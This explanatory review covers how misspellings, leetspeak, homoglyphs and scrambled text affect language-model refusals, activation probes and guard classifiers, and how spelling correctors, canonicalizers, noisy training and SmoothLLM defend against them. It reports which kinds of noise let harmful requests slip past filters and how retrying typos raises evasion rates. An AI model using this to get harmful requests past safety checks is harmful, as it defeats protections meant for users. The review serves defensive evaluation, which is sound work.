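Larger models generally read noisy text better. These are some of the maths scores that Zhuo and colleagues measured for Qwen3 models answering without a separate reasoning stage:

| Model size (parameters) | Clean | Typos in 30% of eligible words | All eligible words shuffled |
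|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 90.9% | 33.1% | 7.1% |
| 14 billion | 94.7% | 54.0% | 26.7% |
| 32 billion | 95.8% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| 235 billion | 94.8% | 50.3% | 71.6% |

The smallest model is in a sense protected from shuffled harmful requests because it can't read them, and the same seems to have happened with Mistral 7B and SORRY-Bench's encoded requests. Failure to understand requests may also partly explain a result from Giarrusso and colleagues, who had 48 students try to get past the safety measures of a 7-billion-parameter model. The students succeeded in 9.4% of the 139 conversations that used encoding or obfuscation, a group that includes misspellings. That was the lowest rate of the seven families of techniques, and it was well within the margin of error of the 6.4% rate for the 110 conversations with no special technique. The study didn't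 check whether the model had understood the obfuscated requests.

This protection disappears as models improve. If one model understands 10% of noisy harmful requests and a better one understands 80%, and both refuse half of those they understand, the harmful compliance rate rises from 5% to 40%. The better model would have to refuse about 94% of the noisy requests it understands to get back to 5%. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) discusses a principle called "safety-capability parity", under which safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

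But a model that can read a misspelled request well can also recognise the harm in it. Zhuo and colleagues suggest using such models to detect disguised harmful text, though they warn that heavy noise would still make the models unreliable. A model that reasons before answering may have a further advantage, because it can rewrite a harmful request in correct spelling before deciding whether to answer. The rewritten request is closer to the text used in its refusal training. In the maths tests, models often wrote out a clean version of the problem first, and telling Qwen3 30B to do so raised its score from 71.6% to 76.0% when 30% of the eligible words were shuffled. With heavier noise, rewriting stopped helping because the model could no longer work out what the text meant.

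Model size alone therefore can't predict which effect will be stronger, which fits the mixed results so far. Larger models tended to be safer in the tests by Vega and colleagues, while Sarabamoun found no clear relation. A tester can measure the two effects separately by adding the same noise to the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The share of harmless requests answered correctly estimates u, and the refusal rate on the harmful ones then shows whether refusal has kept pace with understanding.

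## Testing the filters around the model

A chatbot can understand a misspelled request while the filter around it fails to recognise the same request as harmful. A guard classifier has its own training data and is usually smaller than the model it protects. Many probes read the main model's activations at only one position in the text, whereas the main model can draw on every position and keeps computing while it writes its answer. In the experiments that produced the response flips described earlier, David and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B understood at least 98% of requests with light typos. The same kind of typos made a probe on that model miss more than five times as many harmful messages.

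### Detection and false alarms

Most filters give each message a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Some guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard models, output "safe" or "unsafe" without a score. *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability that the guard assigns to its first word, so testers can compare guards at the same false alarm rate.

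Operators care a great deal about false alarms because nearly all messages are harmless. If a service receives a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a filter with a detection rate of 97.4% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 974 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag almost 50,000 harmless ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes for Google's Gemini models and chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for the same reason.

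The usual overall score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a random harmful message gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It also equals the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so a serious loss of detection at low false alarm rates can barely change it. If detection fell by 12 points at every false alarm rate up to 1% and stayed the same at all others, AUC would fall by only 0.12 points, because those rates make up a hundredth of the range.

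Even on ordinary test data, a filter's AUC and its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate can look very different. Groq's *llama prompt guard 2 22m*, a documentation page for a small Meta filter, gives an AUC of 99.5% but a detection rate of 88.7% at 1% false alarms, so the filter misses about one attack in nine. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) likewise found kinds of attack that a detector ranked well overall but seldom caught at its deployment threshold.

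A tester also has to decide whether to reset the filter's threshold when the text becomes noisy. Keeping it fixed shows what users would experience, but the false alarm rate and the share of harmful messages caught may both change. Resetting it so that noisy harmless messages again cause 1% false alarms shows how well the filter can still separate harmful messages from harmless ones. A thorough test reports both results. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay in place when the model underneath changes. For a fixed threshold, it divides the actual false alarm rate by the target. A noise test could use the same ratio, where 3 means three times as many false alarms as planned.

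### What three typos do to a probe

David and colleagues trained and tested a probe on 168,440 messages from 29 public collections. About a third were harmful, including unsafe requests, scams and prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model ignore its instructions. The probe took the activations from Llama's last layer at the token that ends the user's message, multiplied each by a learned weight and added up the results. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the messages and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every message had served as test data.

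They then added the light noise from their refusal experiment to the test messages, an average of 3.3 changed characters each.

| | Clean | Noisy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 99.80% | 99.25% | −0.55 points |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% | −12.0 |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% | −2.8 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of harmful messages that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. In the example service, another 120 harmful messages a day would get past the filter. The AUC figures barely show this increase, and a tester who used a 5% false alarm rate would have found a much smaller problem.

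These detection rates are already based on a new threshold for the noisy messages, so recalibration can't recover the loss. An operator who kept the old threshold would probably also see more false alarms, because typos raised the scores of some harmless messages.

Only a minority of harmful messages had large drops in score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median change was practically zero, but the scores of the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49.

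A message that gets past the probe still has to get past the model's refusal training. If the model helped with 5% of the harmful messages that reached it, the share that both evaded the probe and got help would rise from 0.13% to 0.73%. The real figure could be higher if the model is more likely to answer the messages that evade the probe.

### A large shift that soon fades

A model's activations at one token form a vector with thousands of dimensions. David and colleagues measured how far a typo turns that vector. At the misspelled token, a neighbouring-key error turned it by an average of 43 to 56 degrees in the three models they studied and hardly changed its length. For comparison, the vectors at the ends of different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average in Llama. The typo's effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

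The angle limits how much the score of a simple probe can change. If an arrow of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves by

2R sin(θ/2)

Turning the arrow by 45 degrees moves its tip by 0.77R. When a typo was ten tokens before the position that the probe reads, the arrow at that position turned by only 4.7 degrees, which moves the tip by 0.08R. The probe's score can change by at most the distance the tip moves multiplied by the size of the probe's weights, and it changes less if the tip moves in a direction to which the probe gives little weight.

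When an error comes at the end of a question, no text follows over which its effect can fade. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned the arrow by 7.9 degrees, and a more unusual final character turned it by 26.4 degrees. In the question about the capital of "Crance", the arrow turned by 44.2 degrees, but Llama still answered Paris.

The 12-point loss therefore depends on noise near the end of the message, where the probe reads. David and colleagues say that real users make each of these errors, but they don't claim that the combination matches real typing. In a long message, most ordinary typos would be far from the end and should matter less. The measurements of the arrow used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. The noisy test messages had no such restriction, so some of the loss may come from words that the tokenizer split differently.

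### Errors near the end and errors throughout

A probe can also combine readings from many positions. David and colleagues compared five designs on the light noise and the heavy noise, which put a typo in every second word. The last two rows of the table show repairs to the original probe. The team tested these repairs only on errors near the end.

| Probe | Loss of detection, errors near the end | Loss of detection, errors throughout |
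|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Average of the last 16 positions | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all positions | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Weighted average of all positions | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring positions | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Last position, trained on noisy text | 3.7 | – |
| End of a fixed suffix | 0.6 | – |

All losses are measured at a 1% false alarm rate. For the probe that reads only the last position, about three changes near the end caused a larger loss than typos in half the words. Using a more complex classifier at that position didn't help, as it lost 12.5 points, so the problem is where the probe reads.

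Reading every position nearly removes the effect of errors near the end, because most positions are unaffected. When errors occur throughout the message, how the probe combines the positions matters more. A plain average gives the disturbed positions as much influence as the others. The weighted average can give them less, and the last design in this group, which Kramár and colleagues introduced as MultiMax, keeps only the highest scores. Equal weighting can't fully explain the 16.8-point loss, since a plain average of the last 16 positions lost only 4.5 points. The two plain-average probes also differed in other ways; for example, the one that read every position included a small neural network.

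### Training on noisy text and adding a suffix

Switching to a different kind of probe means rebuilding part of a working system, so David and colleagues also tried two fixes that keep the original design. In one, they added random combinations of typos, wrong capitals and wrong punctuation near the end of each training message. Detection on noisy text rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and detection on clean text stayed at about 97.5%. Some loss remained even when a message had only one error of a kind used in training, with detection between 93.8% and 98.0%.

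The other repair uses the fading. The software adds about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of this suffix. The software then discards the suffix, so it doesn't influence the model's answer. A probe retrained to read at that point detected 99.3% of clean harmful messages and 98.7% of noisy ones. This loss was about a sixth of the loss that remained after training on noisy text. The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

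The tests so far used new messages from collections the probe had trained on. To test it on unfamiliar collections, David and colleagues trained it on all the collections except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each collection. Across the seven collections that contained both harmful and harmless messages, the probe detected an average of 38.9% of clean harmful messages at a 1% false alarm rate, and 35.4% with light noise. Unfamiliar data therefore lowered detection far more than typos did. The average understates the effect of typos, because detection can't fall much in collections where the probe already catches almost nothing. In the two collections where the probe worked best, typos lowered detection by 8 and 11 points.

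The suffix raised detection of clean messages in the unfamiliar collections to 47.2%, but noise then lowered detection by 4.5 points, slightly more than without the suffix. The suffix's ability to undo nearly all the harm from typos may therefore be limited to messages like those in the training data.

Kramár and colleagues describe another safeguard that might help with typos, although they designed it for cost and accuracy. The system relies on the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and passes the message to a language model when the score is in between. If a typo moved a harmful message into the middle range, the language model could still flag it. The message would get through, however, if the typo pushed its score below the lower threshold.

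### Guard classifiers and typos

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models as guards on 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones. A program picked out the keywords in each request and put one typo in each keyword, using neighbouring keys for inserted and replaced letters. The models all date from before 2025, but some were widely used. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guard downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025.

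The table shows seven of the models. "Typos" means a mixture of deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters.

| Guard | Misses, clean → typos | False alarms, clean → typos | Misses, leetspeak | False alarms, leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% → 28% | 0% → 0% | 40% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% → 23% | 1% → 2% | 7% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% → 8% | 0% → 0% | 10% | 21% |
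| MD-Judge | 3% → 25% | 0% → 0% | 23% | 13% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% → 40% | 0% → 0% | 41% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% → 0% | 3% → 50% | 0% | 99% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% → 2% | 1% → 12% | 0% | 92% |

IBM's Granite Guardian models flagged almost all the unsafe requests, but the smaller model also flagged half of the safe requests when they contained typos and nearly all of them when they were in leetspeak. It seems to have learned that odd spelling is itself a sign of danger, which would explain why it caught so many unsafe requests. With typos, most of the other guards missed more unsafe requests but raised hardly any extra false alarms. With leetspeak, many of them made more errors of both kinds.

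The rise in Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate from 1% to 8% is small but unlikely to be chance. The guard missed only one clean request, so at most one answer can have improved. The rise therefore comes from either 7 new misses and no improvement or 8 new misses and one improvement. The McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.016 in the first case and 0.039 in the second.

Someone who can try several typos is more likely to get a request past the filter, just as repeated attempts are more likely to succeed against the main model. When Bassani and Sanchez counted a request as missed if any of the five kinds of typo got it through, the miss rate of Llama Guard 3 8B rose to 20%.

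Every keyword in these tests had a typo, whereas real typos also fall on unimportant words, so the figures don't describe ordinary typing. The guards also worked at different thresholds, so Llama Guard may miss more partly because it raises fewer false alarms. The 100 safe requests are too few to check a 1% false-alarm target, since a guard with a rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms among them. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 safe requests.

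### Polish guards on clean and noisy text

Krasnodębska and colleagues built the clean version of PL-Guard from 50 texts in each of 14 categories of harm and 200 safe texts. Most are answers from language models rather than user messages. The noisy version contains the same 900 texts with keyboard typos, errors that imitate faulty scanning, and other character changes. One change replaces every accented Polish letter with its plain form, which counts as a single edit but can alter the whole text. This is largely why the two versions differ by an average of 54 characters.

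The results are macro F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. Macro F1 averages this score with the corresponding score for safe texts. A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard that flags every text scores about 0.44 on this set.

| Classifier | Clean | Noisy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, PL-Guard data only | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
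| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| HerBERT, all training data | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −0.057 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −0.080 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as published | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, all training data | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B, all training data | 0.929 | 0.748 | −0.181 |

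Noise lowered every score in the table, but by very different amounts. A retrained Llama Guard had the highest score on clean text but lost 0.124 on noisy text. When trained on the researchers' own 6,487 texts, HerBERT, a much smaller model made for Polish, scored almost as high on clean text and lost only 0.014 on noisy text. Adding more than 140,000 translated texts to its training data made HerBERT slightly better on clean text but worse on noisy text. The guard with the highest clean score was therefore the wrong choice for noisy messages.

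General-purpose models also varied in how much their scores fell. With only the category names as instructions, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.812 to 0.559, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 0.810 to 0.741. Weaker reading ability is unlikely to explain the larger model's fall.

Krasnodębska and colleagues give no separate false alarm rates, and readers can't work them out from F1. On this test set, a guard that misses 100 of the 700 unsafe texts and flags none of the safe ones has an F1 of 0.86. A guard that catches every unsafe text but flags 74 of the 200 safe ones also scores 0.86. The table therefore can't show whether noise made the guards miss more harm or block more harmless text.

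### Newer models as moderators

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models classified Chinese texts before and after a program replaced some characters with similar-looking forms. People could identify the original character in 99% of the altered forms, but the models' miss rate rose by 6.1 points and their false alarm rate by 4.7. About 24% of the decisions that were correct on the original text became wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right, much as typos flipped refusals in both directions.

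Accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the altered characters were in the words that determined the right label, and by 2.1 points when they were elsewhere. The false alarm rate rose by about 5 points in both cases, so the models may have reacted partly to the strange appearance of the text, regardless of its meaning. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect and creative typography can also look unusual.

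Some detectors are much more robust. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a detector for harmful Chinese chat whose F1 fell by only 0.0014 when half of the content words were written in Latin letters. The test used 500 messages, and this paper too reports F1 rather than the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, telling a guard to expect disguised characters helped only a little, raising the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was changed by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Developers can also change how the guard splits text. According to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* has a modified tokenizer that resists inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. Bassani and Sanchez suggest cleaning up the input before the guard reads it, which could reduce both misses and false alarms if the cleaning restores the intended words.

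## Correcting the spelling before the safety check

If typos make a filter miss harmful messages, developers can correct the text before it reaches the filter. A spelling corrector predicts the intended word, and a canonicalizer reverses a fixed list of character substitutions, such as "0" for "o".

### How a spelling corrector chooses a word

Suppose someone types "How do I fnd a good doctor near me?" The corrector doesn't find "fnd" in its dictionary, so it collects similar words. "Find", "fund", "fond" and "fend" each need one added letter. It then picks the word w with the highest value of

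P(typed text | w) × P(w | context)

The first factor is the chance that a person who meant w would type "fnd", and the second is the chance that w appears at that point in the sentence. Leaving out the vowel is about equally likely for all four words, so the choice depends on the second factor. If "find" has a 90% chance of appearing there and "fund" has a 1% chance, "find" is about 90 times as likely to be the intended word.

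Simple correctors ignore the rest of the sentence and prefer common words. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, describe one that does use the sentence:

1. It counts the edits that separate each typed string from every entry in a dictionary, allowing for words that have run together.
2. It turns the counts into probabilities. Each extra edit divides a candidate's probability by about 2.7.
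3. It hides one position at a time and has BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts missing words, estimate how well each candidate fits there. It multiplies the two probabilities.
4. It goes through the sentence about twice, so that a better guess for one word helps with its neighbours.
5. If several versions of the sentence remain, another language model helps to choose between them by how natural they are.

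A corrector that changes only strings missing from its dictionary can't repair real-word errors, such as "weak" for "week", and it can damage correct words that the dictionary lacks. Keller and colleagues give the example of a news sentence about airstrikes that had killed "at peast 10 militqnts". Pyspellchecker, a simple corrector, restored "militants" but changed "peast" to "past" and the correctly spelled "airstrikes" to "airstrips". A safety filter applied after this correction would not receive "airstrikes", one of the most informative words in the sentence.

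### What fixed rules can and can't repair

A canonicalizer turns "g00d d0ct0r" into "good doctor" but doesn't correct typos such as "doctro", so it never has to choose between "find" and "fund". A careless rule can still corrupt correct text, for example by turning "100 mg" into "1oo mg". Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) therefore exempt numbers, web addresses and email addresses from their rules in *Baszta*.

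Correcting homoglyphs, which are different characters that look alike, requires a separate list. Unicode normalization, a standard procedure that merges different encodings of the same character, treats the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" as separate letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, uses a table of look-alikes for this reason.

Such rules do little for ordinary misspellings. In *NormDetect* (2026), also about detecting AI-written text, normalization didn't change how many misspelled texts an existing detector caught. Zhang and colleagues built a canonicalizer that standardises character forms, capitals and spaces, hoping to reduce the many scrambled versions of a request to a single text. It merged 0% of them, because it left the letters inside the words scrambled.

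### Early tests on text classifiers

The first tests of correction as a defence used classifiers that sorted news, reviews and emails. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug, a program that finds the words a classifier relies on most and misspells them. They then put an off-the-shelf spelling corrector in front of a four-label classifier that was 88% accurate on clean text.

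| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy without corrector | Accuracy with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted letter | 12% | 82% |
| One swapped pair | 15% | 77% |
| One replaced letter | 12% | 75% |
| One deleted letter | 14% | 62% |
| Two replaced letters | 12% | 55% |
| Two deleted letters | 14% | 34% |

The second edit barely affected the unprotected classifier but greatly affected the corrector. Deleting two letters from "doctor" can produce "dotr", which is closer to "dot" than to "doctor". Random guessing would score about 25%, so the corrector helped little against two deletions.

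Correction could also help this classifier more than it would help a modern model. The classifier had a fixed list of words and treated every string outside the list as the same unknown word, so a typo removed all the information the word carried. A chatbot can usually still recognize "doctro" as "doctor".

Gao and colleagues objected to correcting spelling because it was slow and could help an attacker by making a deliberately misspelled message look normal. About 70% of the unknown strings in their email collection occurred in spam, so correcting odd spellings would have removed evidence of spam.

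### When the most accurate corrector isn't the safest

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared correcting misspellings with training the model on misspelled text. They attacked a version of BERT that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. A program tried every permitted edit to a review, stopping if one changed the label.

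Their corrector identifies each word from its first letter, its last letter and the unordered set of letters in between, along with the surrounding words. It has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it can't identify the intended word, one version replaces it with the neutral word "a", and another uses a second corrector with a larger vocabulary.

| Defence | Clean text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
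| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on successful misspellings | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Existing corrector (After the Deadline) | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| New corrector with larger vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| New corrector with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Correction clearly beat training here. The version with the neutral word did best, even though it was worse at correcting spelling. In a separate test that misspelled nearly every longer word, it got 10.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the version with the larger vocabulary.

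Pruthi and colleagues explain this by counting how many different texts an attacker can get past the corrector. For every 100 misspellings of a word, the neutral-word version passed on about 11 different results, the version with the larger vocabulary about 15, and a version that left unrecognised words unchanged about 30. If a filter always classifies the same text the same way, someone who tries 100 misspellings against the neutral-word version gets only about 11 distinct attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 10%.

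The version that used the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% on another task, judging whether two sentences meant the same, because it changed correctly spelled names. A chatbot could hardly answer a question about a person whose name had been replaced with "a".

### Errors the corrector did not expect

Pruthi and colleagues trained their corrector on words with letters added, dropped, swapped or replaced by a neighbouring key, always between the first and last letters. Keller and colleagues tested it on 400 sentences with a wider range of noise, including phonetic spellings, look-alike characters and missing spaces. They scored each repaired sentence on how closely it matched the meaning of the original, with higher scores being better.

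| Noise | Pyspellchecker | Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | BERT-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring keys | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Missing or misplaced spaces | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Phonetic spelling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

BERT-Defense did best on all four, but phonetic spelling remained difficult. When BERT-Defense failed, it tended to produce a sensible sentence that the writer hadn't meant. It turned "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" into "two large dogs rolling in the grass", although the dogs in the original were running. Pruthi and colleagues' corrector left the sentence as it was. A fluent mistake may be worse for a safety filter than an obvious failure, because nothing in the fluent version suggests that anything went wrong.

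All three programs introduced some errors into clean sentences. BERT-Defense also took 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer, compared with 0.1 seconds for Pruthi and colleagues' corrector, though newer hardware would be faster. The experiment measured how well the programs restored sentences, so it can't show how much more harmful text a filter would catch with the slower program.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Earlier tests had restricted edits in five ways: they kept the first letter of each word, kept the last letter, skipped words of fewer than four letters, used only lowercase English letters, and never edited the same word twice. The researchers lifted these restrictions one at a time, using a program they wrote called Charmer, which searches for the most damaging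 edits to a sentence. They tested it on film reviews against Pruthi and colleagues' corrector and against robust encoding, which gives similarly spelled words the same code. The table shows how often Charmer changed a correct label to a wrong one.

| Restriction lifted | Spelling corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1% |
| Short words | 75% | 1% |
| Same word twice | 74% | 5% |
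| Last letter | 94% | 72% |
| First letter | 99% | 89% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99% | 98% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Robust encoding looked almost perfect until the attacker could use other characters. The corrector was weak even with every restriction on the attacker, because Charmer could make up to ten edits, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had tried at most two. Without restrictions, Charmer needed only 1.3 edits on average.

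These rates come from a search guided by the classifier's scores, so an ordinary user's typos would do much less damage. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also accept that an edit may spoil one word as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning. Still, the restrictions aren't realistic, because TextBugger, a program of this kind from 2019, already inserts spaces into words. MulTypo, the typo generator described earlier, never selects a word's first letter either, so a corrector tested only on its typos would look better than it is.

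### Newer canonicalizers and the closed-loop problem

The 2026 evidence on canonicalizers has a similar weakness. Górski and colleagues trained a Polish safety classifier with five labels: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their canonicalizer replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins letters separated by spaces, shortens repeated characters and reverses leetspeak. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many individual label decisions changed.

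| Alteration | Changed without canonicalizer | Changed with canonicalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The canonicalizer removed about two thirds of the changes without any retraining. It doesn't restore missing accents, so the missing-accents row is the same in both columns. Combined alterations were much harder to undo than most single ones.

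Górski and colleagues point out that they reversed substitutions they had applied themselves, so their results show little about how the method would handle someone who invents new ones. None of the six alterations was an ordinary typo. All the prompts were harmful, so the experiment can't show whether the canonicalizer causes false alarms.

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured how much it helps to know the substitutions in advance. They tested a model that chooses between named options, such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral", rather than writing text. Under twelve kinds of Unicode change, including invisible characters and look-alikes, the model lost an average of 34.9% of its correct answers. The loss fell to 23.7% with correction rules written before the researchers had looked at those changes, and to 1.5% with rules written by people who knew the list.

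Neither set of rules changed average accuracy on clean text. A new kind of change to the text would bring back much of the loss, at least until somebody wrote a rule for it. Someone who tested only the informed rules on the changes they were written for would miss this and conclude that the problem was solved.

### Three places to put the correction

An operator can replace the user's message with the corrected text, show the corrected text only to the filter, or let the filter check both versions and block the message if it flags either one.

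| Placement | Missed harm | False alarms | Answer the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the message | Falls if the correction restores harmful words | Fall if odd spelling was causing them, rise if a correction creates a harmful word | Answers the corrected message, even if the correction is wrong |
| Filter reads corrected text only | As above, but a wrong correction can hide harm that the model still understands | As above | Answers the original message, unless the filter blocks it |
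| Filter reads both | No higher than for either version alone | No lower than for either version alone | Answers the original message, unless the filter blocks it |

One advantage of replacing the original message with the corrected one is that the filter and the model receive the same text. If the corrector changes "airstrikes" to "airstrips", both receive "airstrips". If only the filter receives the corrected text, it may approve a message about airstrips while the model answers one about airstrikes.

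The main drawback of replacement is that it affects everyone. In the example service with a million messages a day, light typos let another 120 harmful messages past the probe. A corrector that caught all 120 but changed the meaning of 0.5% of messages would give about 5,000 people an answer to a question they hadn't asked. Many of those mistakes would involve names, which are often missing from dictionaries. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written commands, reduces this risk in one of its checks by matching the full names of objects before correcting single words. When two names fit equally well, the program leaves the word as it is.

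Replacing a prompt with its corrected version can also undo an accidental benefit of noise. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five models on 2,100 prompts and found that leetspeak reduced harmful compliance almost to zero, while failures to understand rose sharply. A perfect correction would return each model to its harmful compliance rate on clean text. This helps if noise had raised the rate, but it increases harmful compliance if the model had been safe only because it couldn't understand the request.

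*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) argues for correcting text before the filter reads it, so that the filter assesses the same meaning the model understands. It also suggests comparing words with a list of high-risk terms by spelling and sound, and passing near matches to a more careful check. The extra check suits uncertain corrections, because a near match isn't enough reason to block someone.

Checking both versions misses the fewest harmful messages at a given threshold, but it combines the false alarms from both. Suppose all 1,000 harmful messages in the example service contain misspellings, and the filter catches 85% of the originals and 95% of the corrected versions. It misses 150 if it checks only the originals and 50 if it checks only the corrected versions. If it checks both, it misses at most 50, and probably not many fewer, because a vague request is hard to recognise in any spelling.

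Suppose that the filter flags 1% of harmless messages in either version and that the corrector changes 30% of messages. The other 70% are the same in both versions, so they can't cause extra false alarms. The changed messages, about 300,000 a day, add at most 1% of their number, or roughly 3,000 false alarms, to the existing 9,990. These extra false alarms all affect people whose spelling the corrector changed, so some groups of writers may be affected more than others.

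An operator who can't accept the extra false alarms has to raise the threshold, which gives up some of the gain in detection. A fair comparison of the three placements therefore sets each to the same total false alarm rate.

### Training on noisy text

Pruthi and colleagues found training on misspellings almost useless, but later results are mixed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who consider training more promising than correction, trained a classifier on edits generated by Charmer, searching for damaging edits throughout training. The share of correct labels that a single edit could overturn fell from 64% to 20%, while accuracy on clean text dropped from 92% to 87%. The researchers chose their training examples in different ways, which may explain much of the disagreement.

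Training, like fixed rules, works less well on unfamiliar noise. When Khan and P trained their model on typos, capitals, look-alikes and invisible characters, its losses fell by only 5.8 percentage points on those kinds of noise and by 3.7 on the Unicode changes it hadn't seen. The probes that David and colleagues trained on noisy text did better, but mostly on errors like those in training.

Operators can combine training with correction. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalizing a detector's training data removed useful examples of altered text, but normalizing only the messages it had to judge was an effective defence. The final detector trains on raw text and normalizes messages before judging them.

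### Paraphrasing, voting and self-checks

A paraphrasing defence has another language model restate the message before the chatbot answers it. In principle, this repairs phonetic spelling, leetspeak and typos at once, but the other model can also change anything else in the message. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of defences on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that paraphrasing raised the over-refusal rate from 8% to 33%. The rate of harmful answers also rose, from 2.5% to 6.5%, so paraphrasing made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The requests weren't deliberately misspelled, so these figures measure the side effects of paraphrasing but not its benefit on noisy text.

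SmoothLLM adds noise instead of removing it. According to *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), it makes several copies of a message, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. It then checks whether most of the answers are refusals and returns one that agrees with the majority. This is meant to block crafted strings that stop working when a few characters change. In *SecurityLingua* (2025), SmoothLLM lowered the average success rate of several attacks from 35% to 7%, but it rejected about 4% of queries in tests of ordinary usefulness.

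A misspelled request doesn't depend on its exact characters, so adding more typos won't necessarily stop it from working. Taking a majority vote over the answers to several noisy copies can still protect against attempts that succeed by chance. If a misspelled request gets harmful help 7% of the time and the added noise doesn't change this, the chance that at least three of five independent copies get harmful help is only 0.3%. Over 100 attempts, voting lowers the chance of at least one success from almost 100% to about 27%. But if each copy has a 90% chance of success, the majority gets harmful help 99% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model's usual behaviour more consistent, even when that behaviour is harmful. It also requires generating a full answer for each copy.

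*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a repair step, which restores each copy after the method corrupts it. Its experiments used crafted strings and reworded requests, so they don't show how well the method handles misspelled requests.

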